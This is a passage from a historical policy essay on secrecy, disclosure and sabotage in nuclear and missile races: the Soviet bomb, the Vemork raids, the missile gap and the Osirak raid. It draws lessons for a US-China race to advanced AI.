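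The letter's effect is less clear. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubted that it was clear the letter would have made a difference by itself. A Soviet agent had already passed on the MAUD report. Holloway said in a 2018 interview, the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and that nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Another review of the book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, nevertheless credits Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Western plans, in early 1942. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) write in *Participation in the Atomic Project of the USSR* that the fate of Flyorov's original letters is still unclear,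 although one reached the government's commissioner for science.

On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed the State Committee of Defence's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), which ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume fission research and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Flyorov's inference was probably not the strongest of the several prompts for the decree, but it was the only one that did not depend on espionage.

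The harm was small at first, because the Soviet project stayed small. As late as May 1945 its leaders were asking for only 400 more people. Stalin turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. He thus learned far more from the use of the bomb than from its absence from the journals. German physicists seem to have missed the clue in the journals entirely. When Werner Heisenberg, the best-known of them, heard about Hiroshima in British captivity, he at first refused to believe that it was an atomic bomb.

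Open publication had also helped Soviet physicists. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish his method of calculating the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain an explosive chain reaction, but he did. Holloway says Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used this paper to work out by 1941 that about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would be enough for a bomb.

### The attacks on Norwegian heavy water

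By the time anyone attacked Vemork, Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme. In December 1941 the Soviet counter-attack outside Moscow and the American entry into the war left Germany facing a long war with too little coal, oil and steel. Army Ordnance announced that it could justify the uranium work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. After a review in February 1942, the army handed the project to the education ministry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later asked Heisenberg how much money he needed, and Heisenberg asked for so little that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Reactor research continued, with perhaps 1,000 people in all.

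The Allies didn't know this. They attacked the heavy-water supply four times.

| Date | Attack | Heavy water | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | British glider force crashes before reaching Vemork | No loss | 41 Allied servicemen, some of whom the Germans executed after capture |
| February 1943 | Norwegian commandos enter the plant | About 500 kg lost, and the production cells wrecked | None |
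| November 1943 | American bombers raid the plant | Production ends for good | About 20 Norwegian civilians |
| February 1944 | Norwegian saboteurs sink the ferry *Hydro* | Most of the remaining stock lost on its way to Germany | 18, of whom 14 were Norwegian |

The commando raid destroyed several months' output of heavy water without killing anyone, but the Germans repaired the cells and resumed production within a few months. They also guarded the plant much better, so the Allies judged a second raid too difficult and sent bombers. Most of the bombs missed, but the Germans gave up on the site and tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany. Saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. They knew that civilians would be on board, and chose a Sunday sailing because it would carry fewer of them. About 80 people died in the four attacks.

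Kurt Diebner, who had run the army's uranium work, said after the war that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never got a reactor going. His view deserves some weight, because the last German reactor came fairly close to a self-sustaining reaction. Heisenberg's group assembled it at Haigerloch in early 1945 with about one and a half tonnes of heavy water, and the physicists thought it needed to be about half as large again. The water lost in the raid and on the ferry might have been enough for the larger reactor, if they had also found the extra uranium. The historian Richard Rhodes goes further and treats the sinking of the ferry as the end of Germany's race for the bomb.

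Mark Walker, who has written extensively on the German project, considers the decisive moment to be the winter of 1941–42, when the army judged that nuclear weapons would not affect the war. Holloway emphasises how fragmented the German physicists were and how little effort Heisenberg put into working out what a bomb would require. Some writers think Heisenberg held back deliberately, a view Holloway reports but doesn't endorse. *Hitler's Bomb Died on a Frozen Plateau*, an article from MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, repeats in its title the popular account that commandos stopped the bomb, but its text dates the project's demotion to reactor research to June 1942, eight months before the commandos arrived.

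Much of the disagreement disappears when the reactor and the bomb are considered separately. The sabotage may well have kept Germany from building a working reactor. To make a bomb, the Germans would then have had to build much larger reactors, extract plutonium from the spent uranium and design a weapon around it. The Americans, with more than 100,000 people on the project, took two years and seven months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. If undisturbed deliveries had given Germany a reactor by the end of 1943, which is a generous assumption, a German bomb developed at the American pace would still have come only in the summer of 1946, more than a year after the surrender.

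Germany therefore probably wouldn't have built a bomb even without the sabotage. The sabotage also produced no net delay, because it didn't slow the United States, which built the first nuclear weapon. It did guard against the risk that a running reactor might persuade Hitler's government to revive the bomb project, and in 1942 the Allies couldn't rule out that a project was already under way. Given what they knew, the commando raid was surely a reasonable decision. The decision to sink the ferry is harder to judge, because by then the war had little more than a year left and the saboteurs were certain to kill some of their own countrymen.

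In the race model, sabotage helps when it sets back the follower, because the leader can then be more careful. But this works only if the leader knows it is ahead. In February 1944 the American project still assumed a close race, so it did not slow down when the ferry carrying German heavy water was sunk.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, a few months after his attempt at secrecy failed, Szilárd turned to disclosure. He drafted a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of German research on nuclear weapons and urging the United States to respond. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he asked Albert Einstein to sign it because the two were old friends and Roosevelt had heard of Einstein but not of Szilárd. Einstein signed in August, and the letter reached Roosevelt in October.

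The letter had less effect on the government than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, which Weart describes as all but inactive. When Szilárd raised the question of secrecy again in April 1940, the only answer he got was that the physicists might censor themselves. The large programme followed the MAUD report, which Roosevelt's science adviser Vannevar Bush presented to him in October 1941. Unlike Einstein's letter, the report included a calculation showing that a bomb could be built within a few years with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium.

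Still, fear of Germany made many scientists willing to build the bomb, especially those who had fled Europe. Without that fear and a war to justify the expense, it is hard to imagine the United States spending 0.4% of its national income on the bomb in a single year, as it did at the peak. The bomb might then have come several years later, though probably less than a decade, because the British had decided in 1941 to go ahead and Soviet physicists were also working on one. Any such delay would have been far longer than the sabotage at Vemork could have achieved, and the warning pushed toward building the bomb sooner.

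The Allies discovered their mistake in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project once he learned that the Germans had given up. Almost no one else did, as the project had its own momentum by then and its target had become Japan. The most useful disclosure would have been of the German army's decision, in early 1942, to give up on a bomb. The Allies would then have known before Fermi's reactor ran and before most of the money was spent, but no one was in a position to tell them.

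After the first chain reaction in Chicago, Szilárd shook Fermi's hand and told him that the day would go down as a black one in human history. In July 1945 he circulated a petition, signed by some 70 scientists, asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been given public terms and had refused to surrender. Edward Teller, who had campaigned with Szilárd for secrecy in 1939, did not sign because Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should stay out of politics. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did everything he could to keep the petition from reaching Truman.

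Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, though he thought the danger of a German bomb partly justified it.

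## The missile gap, 1957–1961, and warnings of an AI race

In the late 1950s, many American officials and scientists believed the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. The expected Soviet lead, known as the missile gap, did not exist, but warnings about it helped justify a very large American build-up.

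### The Gaither report and its leak

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. By then President Dwight Eisenhower had a group of outside experts studying how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The group, called the Security Resources Panel (1957), delivered its findings on 7 November. They became known as the Gaither report, after the panel's first director, H. Rowan Gaither.

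The panel worried most about the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, on which American deterrence rested. If Soviet missiles could destroy the bombers on the ground, the United States could not retaliate, and Soviet leaders might attack or threaten to. The panel thought such a strike could become possible by 1959 and said that failing to act immediately would be an unacceptable risk.

Many of the panel's recommendations were defensive, such as dispersing the bombers, getting them airborne faster and improving the warning radars. These would have made a surprise attack less tempting without threatening anyone. But it also wanted to raise the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. A Soviet planner could not have known that the extra missiles were meant only for retaliation.

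Eisenhower kept the report secret and, in January 1958, approved further studies. Some panel members thought this far too little and campaigned for their proposals. On 20 December 1957 the *Washington Post* published the main findings under a headline about "grave peril". *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process*, a 1961 study of the episode, concludes that the leaks apparently came from both the administration and panel members.

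Because the report stayed secret, the public could not check what newspapers wrote about it. Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* guessed that the panel had recommended striking first, then withdrew the claim two days later. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, nevertheless complained to Eisenhower in March 1958 about the supposed plan for a preventive war. According to a record of an official discussion made available by ICAAD, Vice President Richard Nixon said the published accounts were "fantastically worse" than the report. He saw no great problem in releasing the recommendations but wanted to keep the timetable secret, presumably because it showed when the United States would be most vulnerable. Releasing only the recommendations would have been a sensible compromise, but the government did not declassify the report until 1973.

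The leak alone did not start the build-up. Sputnik had already frightened the public, though Eisenhower resisted a large increase in military spending. The leak made the public's fear more credible by linking it to experts and secret intelligence, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

### Counting the missiles

American intelligence agencies could follow Soviet test flights, so they knew that the missile worked, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), wrote in a draft briefing note in February 1961 that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the threat was so serious. When they found no firm evidence of missile bases, they reasoned that the bases might be in areas they could not see.

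CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes these estimates:

| Date of estimate | Period it describes | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | possibly 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

By September 1961, satellite photographs had given analysts good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had found only five confirmed or possible sites, some still under construction. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), Air Force intelligence still put the number of launchers at about 50. Even the lower estimate turned out to be too high. Daniel Ellsberg, who was then advising the Pentagon, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about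 forty.

The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better model. American fears of a rapid Soviet buildup were at their height when Soviet leaders made this choice. The German army had made a similar decision in 1942, and in both cases the people who most needed to know learned of the decision years later.

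By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 Titan IIs. The missile gap was only one reason for this buildup. Two American ICBMs were in development before Sputnik, and the Minuteman, which was cheaper and quicker to launch, would have appealed to the Air Force anyway. The United States might have built more slowly if it had known the truth about the gap in 1958, but it is hard to say by how much. Learning the truth in 1961 didn't stop the buildup. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, told WGBH that by February or March of that year he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. All the Minuteman missiles entered service after that.

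The American lead created its own danger. In July 1961, military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with an assessment of plans for a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The American Prospect (1994), which published a record of the meeting, reports that some of them apparently expected the best opportunity for an attack to come in late 1963. The race model, in which a wide lead lets the leader be more careful, omits this danger because its teams cannot attack each other.

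### Ellsberg's part

Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, and joined its permanent staff the following year. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he describes colleagues who felt they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". He worked seventy hours a week that first summer, reading secret studies of how a Soviet missile attack might disarm the United States. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

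The new estimate also cast doubt on Ellsberg's view of Soviet aims. He had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to conquer the world, as Hitler had. If so, they should have rushed to build missiles between 1959 and 1962, the only years when they might have been able to disarm the United States, but they built far fewer than they could have. Ellsberg concluded that his fear of a desperate race "was based on illusion", and that he had acquired it from highly classified information. Access to secrets had made him more confident without making him better informed on the central point.

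### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric made the opposite disclosure, in a speech shaped partly by Ellsberg's advice. Time reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved it in advance. Gilpatric said that the United States did not have to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value, and that even after a surprise attack it could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. The speech showed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that the Americans did not believe his claim to be turning out missiles like sausages.

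Gilpatric later said in an interview that the speech was partly about Soviet pressure on Western access to Berlin and partly about discussions with NATO allies (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, 1986).

Some people, including Ellsberg, think the speech helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had been using imaginary missiles to frighten the West. Once the bluff failed, he needed real missiles that could reach the United States. His new ICBM wasn't ready, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles. In September 1961 the Americans estimated that he had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of roughly 1,300 and 2,000 km, most of them aimed at Europe. Such missiles could hit American cities from Cuba, and in the spring of 1962 he decided to send some there. When the Americans discovered them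 that October, the two countries came close to nuclear war.

The argument is plausible, but Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had. The growing American force would have put pressure on him even without Gilpatric's speech. He also wanted to protect Cuba, which exiles had invaded with American support in April 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. Several months passed between the speech and his decision.

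On 17 October 1961, before the speech, Khrushchev announced the Soviet test that took place on 30 October, the largest nuclear explosion in history. Accounts that treat the test as a reply to the speech therefore can't be right. Also on 17 October, he withdrew his deadline for a settlement over Berlin, so he may well have taken the speech as a humiliating answer to a concession.

The speech probably added to Khrushchev's reasons for the Cuban deployment, but he had enough others that he might have gone ahead without it. A private message could have conveyed the same information with less humiliation, but it would not have reassured the allies. The case fits poorly with the theory of Emery-Xu and colleagues that publishing a wide gap calms a race, because Khrushchev responded by trying a cheap and very risky way to catch up.

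### From "Situational Awareness" to American policy

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. He predicted that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. He also took seriously the risk of losing control of such AI. He proposed that the United States get well ahead of China and then, if necessary, use part of its lead for safety work.

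This is the reasoning of the first race model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find several gaps in it. For example, China might attack before the Americans finished, and an American monopoly might help a dictator at home. They also doubt that the American government would choose to spend its lead on safety. The leader in the model always spends its lead this way because it fears a disaster, but a government that doesn't believe in the danger has no such motive.

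In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. Aschenbrenner had argued for something similar, but it isn't clear how much he influenced the commission. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that such ideas were gaining influence but had not yet changed military and industrial policy much. Most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

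The Trump administration then made the language of racing official. It called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and cited competition as a reason not to regulate. But it also allowed the chip maker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a race for survival would hardly allow such sales, and Rendall and colleagues take them as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either.

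In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction. The same month, Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. The White House accord signed later that month is voluntary. By then, the warnings had led to much talk about winning and some promises of outside audits, but no government-imposed slowdown.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to build it first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative of such a race. Some of them work for technology companies, which have an interest in public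 money and light regulation.

China's stated policy fits this view fairly well. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services, and China also proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI that year. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. Flyorov inferred the American bomb project when papers stopped appearing, and it would be a warning sign if Chinese laboratories similarly stopped publishing.

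But in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Chinese developers are also close behind. Their open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed ones. That may reflect only ordinary commercial competition, but it means that China could join a race quickly if its government decided to. And since American export controls have limited China's access to the best chips, its restraint may partly reflect a shortage of chips rather than an unwillingness to race.

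A secret state project remains possible, since Rendall and colleagues are judging mainly from public behaviour. The CIA's analysts likewise argued that there could be missile bases they had not found, but they wrongly estimated that there were many. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would need too many resources to stay hidden, so searching for one would be worthwhile. On present evidence, Chinese companies are competing hard, but the Chinese government is not visibly racing to build superintelligence, though it could start if it came to believe that the United States was doing so.

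However, someone who wants an unassailable lead could see evidence that China isn't racing as an opportunity rather than a reassurance. Katzke and Futerman say that a state could race without a serious risk of war if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean.

### The argument about half-awake governments

Some people who work on AI risk worry that a government that partly understands advanced AI is worse than one that doesn't understand it. A government that thinks of AI as an ordinary industry may still slow it, because voters fear for their jobs or their children. A government that fully understands the danger of losing control has reason to seek a treaty. But they expect a government to race if it understands how powerful AI could be and thinks the threat is China.

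Rendall and colleagues support part of the argument by suggesting that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it. The missile gap is also consistent with the argument, since Americans knew what ICBMs could do but knew very little about what the Soviet Union was doing with them.

Accurate information may not be enough to prevent an arms race. American leaders understood nuclear weapons very well in 1946, when the Baruch Plan for international control failed. Better knowledge of Soviet missiles in 1961 did not end the build-up either, and the first treaty limiting the two countries' strategic arsenals came only in 1972. Katzke and Futerman argue that well-informed states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would still race if it expected the other to. States therefore need some way of checking on their rivals as well as an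 understanding of the danger.

The argument is also too easy to fit to any outcome, because one can say that a government that races only partly understood the danger and that one that holds back understood it. A better test would measure separately how dangerous officials think the technology is and how close they think the rival is, because the two beliefs can have opposite effects. In the race model, more fear of disaster lowers the risk, while news that a rival is close raises it.

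Warnings about danger alone have had modest effects on AI so far. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. That May, many leading researchers signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such fears helped bring about Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models but cannot stop anyone from building them.

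Warnings about a rival have led to more spending than warnings about the technology itself, because they come with a remedy that engineers, generals and companies already want to supply. Fear of Germany, which Einstein's letter had conveyed to Roosevelt, increased spending during the war, and fear of the missile gap did so again. Good news about the rival doesn't reliably reverse the effect, because keeping a lead can be as good a reason to hurry as closing a gap. Trump, for example, says that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so.

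People who warn of both dangers, as Aschenbrenner did, thus can't count on their audience to give the two equal weight. The commission's recommendation adopted the ideas of a race and a Manhattan Project, while Aschenbrenner's idea of using the lead to work on safety depended on a later decision that nobody had promised to make.

Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions as well as warnings. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. This benefited the United States too, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hit American cities. A method for keeping control of advanced AI could be worth sharing with rivals for the same reason, provided that it doesn't also help them build more powerful systems.

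## Iraq's nuclear programme after the bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States and its allies over Kuwait in 1991, and many people credit the raid. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. But after the war inspectors found a secret Iraqi weapons programme much larger than anything Israel had bombed, and several scholars think the raid led Iraq to start it.

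### The reactor and its limits

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. But according to the political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), by 1971 it was considering a bomb because it feared an Israeli one. Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor for testing materials. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

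Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium. A reactor makes plutonium when spare neutrons strike ordinary uranium, and a reactor of this kind has few spare neutrons. Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make varied widely. Reiter collected the Iraqi, French and Israeli figures below, and the other two come from the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983).

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
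|---|---|---|
| CIA, using only vacant places in the core | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| CIA, with uranium around the core | up to 10 kg | 6 months |

Reiter's minimum of five kilograms is for a very sophisticated bomb. Iraq may not have been able to design one, so it would probably have needed more material and more time to produce it. The figures also assume that nobody interfered.

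France and the IAEA were well placed to interfere if Iraq tried to make plutonium for a bomb at the reactor. French technicians were to work there until 1989 and file daily reports, and IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it. The CIA thought Iraq would find it very difficult to put uranium around the core without the French or the IAEA noticing.

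These controls had gaps. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980, claiming that an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and others argued that inspection would probably fail. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed at the site in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

The fuel was arguably the greater danger, because France had delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched enough for a weapon. France wanted to switch to a fuel that was useless for bombs, but Iraq at first refused. French officials also told the United States about secret measures to make the fuel harder to use in a weapon, such as irradiating it in advance. It isn't clear whether Israel knew about these measures, according to a National Security Archive briefing republished as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). As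 with the German army's decision in 1942, the people planning an attack may not have known a reassuring fact.

### What Israel tried first

Israel asked France to cancel the sale. When that failed, it leaked claims about the reactor's military potential to the press, hoping to embarrass the French government. This disclosure did not stop the sale either. France knew what it was selling, thought its safeguards were adequate and valued its trade with Iraq.

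In April 1979, explosions in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer in southern France damaged reactor parts that were waiting to be shipped. Reiter attributes the explosions to Israeli intelligence and says Israeli agents may also have killed an Egyptian nuclear engineer in Paris and two Iraqi engineers. Bombs went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers. None of this stopped the project. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* includes the judgement that destroying the reactor core in the warehouse would have delayed the reactor by years.

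In October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an air strike on Osirak to his security cabinet. The deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb. Other opponents feared that even a successful strike would only postpone the problem, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Begin, who thought he was preventing another Holocaust, prevailed. Israel struck before the reactor began operating so that the bombs would not spread radioactive material. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

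The Iraqi programme was in poor shape by then. Saddam, now president, had jailed two of its leading scientists, and the war with Iran was using up the country's money. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, interviewed several of the programme's scientists after the American invasion of 2003. She concluded that Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon before the raid had been "both directionless and disorganized".

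### The second programme

Braut-Hegghammer (2011) reassessed the raid in *Revisiting Osirak*, using these interviews and other new Iraqi sources. She found that the raid prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route.

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of the jailed physicists, to work on the programme, which Jafar would eventually run. Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the work had to be secret. France declined to rebuild Osirak, and the scientists turned from plutonium to enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. They worked on two methods, one using electromagnets and the other fast-spinning centrifuges.

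Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These are the usual figures, but they appear to come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whom other insiders distrust. After defecting, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal called Hamza a professional liar, and David Albright, a former inspector who had written an article with Hamza, decided that Hamza had begun to exaggerate. The $10 billion also seems to be a total for the whole effort, not an annual budget. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's lower figure of 5,000 people. Even by that count, the workforce grew more than tenfold if the starting figure of 400 is right.

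On 17 August 1981, ten weeks after the raid, US State Department analysts wrote that it had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in eventually getting a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021).

### Why outsiders missed it

Two years after the raid, the CIA had still found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. It had noticed Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but it was looking for another reactor. It thought Iraq could not make material for a bomb before the 1990s without much more foreign help, and even then only if a foreign supplier sold it a large reactor fairly soon. It had also seen signs that Iraq was interested in enriching uranium with lasers, but did not expect this to produce material for a weapon in the foreseeable future.

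Enrichment required neither French staff nor regular deliveries of reactor fuel. Iraq secretly obtained uranium ore from its own mines and from abroad, and Soviet intelligence officers taught it to disguise and disperse its facilities. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* describes how Saddam's main rule for the programme was not to seek sensitive help from foreigners, though his son-in-law broke it. The rule would have made leaks less likely, but it must also have slowed the work.

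Iraq also stayed in the NPT. Jafar argued that leaving would reveal its plans and that Iraq could deceive its enemies better from inside the treaty. IAEA inspectors kept visiting and could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, which made the programme look finished.

In the 1991 war, American and allied aircraft missed large parts of the programme because their planners did not know those parts existed. Iraq admitted inspectors afterwards only because it had lost the war and the ceasefire required it. The extent of the enrichment effort surprised the inspectors. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more and plans for 1,000. The inspectors destroyed what the bombing had missed and kept Iraq from rebuilding it. In 1992 they supervised the demolition of the weapons-design complex at Al Atheer, and by early 1994 they had sent the last of the highly enriched uranium out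 of the country.

### Whether the raid bought time

Reiter thinks Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case that the raid worked. Tamsett argues that the raid closed the plutonium route and forced Iraq into enrichment, where it never overcame problems of supply, science and engineering. Enrichment also took resources that Iraq might have spent on secret plutonium reactors. Iraq began designing one in 1985 but gave it up in 1988, at least partly for this reason. Tamsett adds that the raid drew attention to Iraq's ambitions, which made it harder for Iraq to buy sensitive equipment.

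Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, thinks the raid delayed Iraq just long enough to keep it from ever getting a bomb. On this view, the delay only had to last until something else stopped Saddam, as the Gulf War did in 1991. Estimates of the delay range from the "five to ten years" or more in *Israel's Attack On OSIRAQ*, a thesis based partly on interviews, to the 15 years that Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, once suggested.

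Some of Tamsett's evidence is weak. He thinks Osirak could have made 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Iraq still bought a good deal abroad, including centrifuge technology from West Germany, and its secret reactor never got beyond theoretical studies. But he may be partly right that the raid raised suspicion of Iraq. Reiter finds this argument puzzling, since the raid revealed nothing new about Iraq's plans. In 1983, however, the CIA thought suppliers had become more aware of the risk and would probably insist on tougher safeguards, though it attributed their awareness to Saddam's own clumsiness in publicly asking other countries, after the raid, to help the Arabs get nuclear weapons.

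Defenders and critics of the raid disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left Osirak alone. Defenders assume that Iraq would have made plutonium there despite the French and the IAEA, or would have put its money into secret reactors. Critics assume that Osirak would have run under inspection and contributed little to a bomb, while the weapons effort continued to lack direction.

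The evidence favours the critics on Osirak. The reactor was inefficient, cheating would have been easy to notice, and France could have cut off the fuel. By 1991 Iraq had also not solved several problems of weapon design that it would have faced with plutonium too. It probably wouldn't have had a bomb by then even without the raid, so the fact that it had none is weak evidence that the raid worked.

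It is much less certain what Saddam would have done without the raid, once Osirak had disappointed him. Captured Iraqi records show that between 1978 and 1981 he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. The Iraqi scientists who later called the early programme peaceful had obvious reasons to say so. Before the raid, Saddam seems to have wanted nuclear weapons but to have had no organised programme to build them, and he might well have started a secret one eventually. Reiter acknowledges this possibility but thinks the raid made Saddam start sooner.

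Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have enough material for one bomb. That would have been about 12 years after he returned to work. Without the raid, Saddam might have lost patience with Osirak in 1985 and started a secret programme that went at the same pace. Iraq would then have reached the same point in about 1997, which would mean the raid brought the danger forward by about four years. If Saddam would have started a secret programme in 1982 anyway, the raid made almost no difference. It produced a net delay only if Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb before 1993, and Osirak was unlikely to provide one under inspection.

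Jafar's date was probably optimistic, since Iraq had only one working centrifuge when he gave it. Governments can badly misjudge how close they are to a bomb. Libyan officials believed they were five years away when they were nowhere near one, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP's account of a seminar where Braut-Hegghammer spoke about both countries. She still thinks Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. If she is right, the invasion did more than the raid to stop Iraq from getting a bomb.

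### When an attack drives a project into hiding

The raid destroyed a visible and partly inspected project, and Iraq replaced it with a hidden and better-funded one. Israel did not know where most of the second programme was, so it could not easily have attacked it. An attack is most likely to backfire in this way when the target has the scientists and money to start again and the attacker cannot send inspectors afterwards.

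In 2007 Israel bombed Al Kibar, a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria did not rebuild it, which the Arms Control Association article attributes to a lack of scientific capacity. Al Kibar was also secret and uninspected, so the attack did not end the presence of any outside inspectors or resident technicians, whereas the attack on Osirak ended the presence of both.

An attack may also be worth the loss of inspection if the project is close to success and the inspectors cannot stop it. If France had sold Iraq the reactor it originally wanted, with no foreign staff and no control over the fuel, Begin's case for the raid would have been much stronger. Iraq might still have started again in secret, but the raid would at least have destroyed a real source of material for bombs.

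Osirak was also an unusually easy target because so much of Iraq's programme depended on one building. Reiter says Iran and North Korea learned from the raid to disperse and conceal their facilities. Iran's enrichment programme, later the target of cyber sabotage and air strikes, was therefore much harder to destroy in a single attack.

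## Iran's enrichment programme, exposed and sabotaged, 2002–2026

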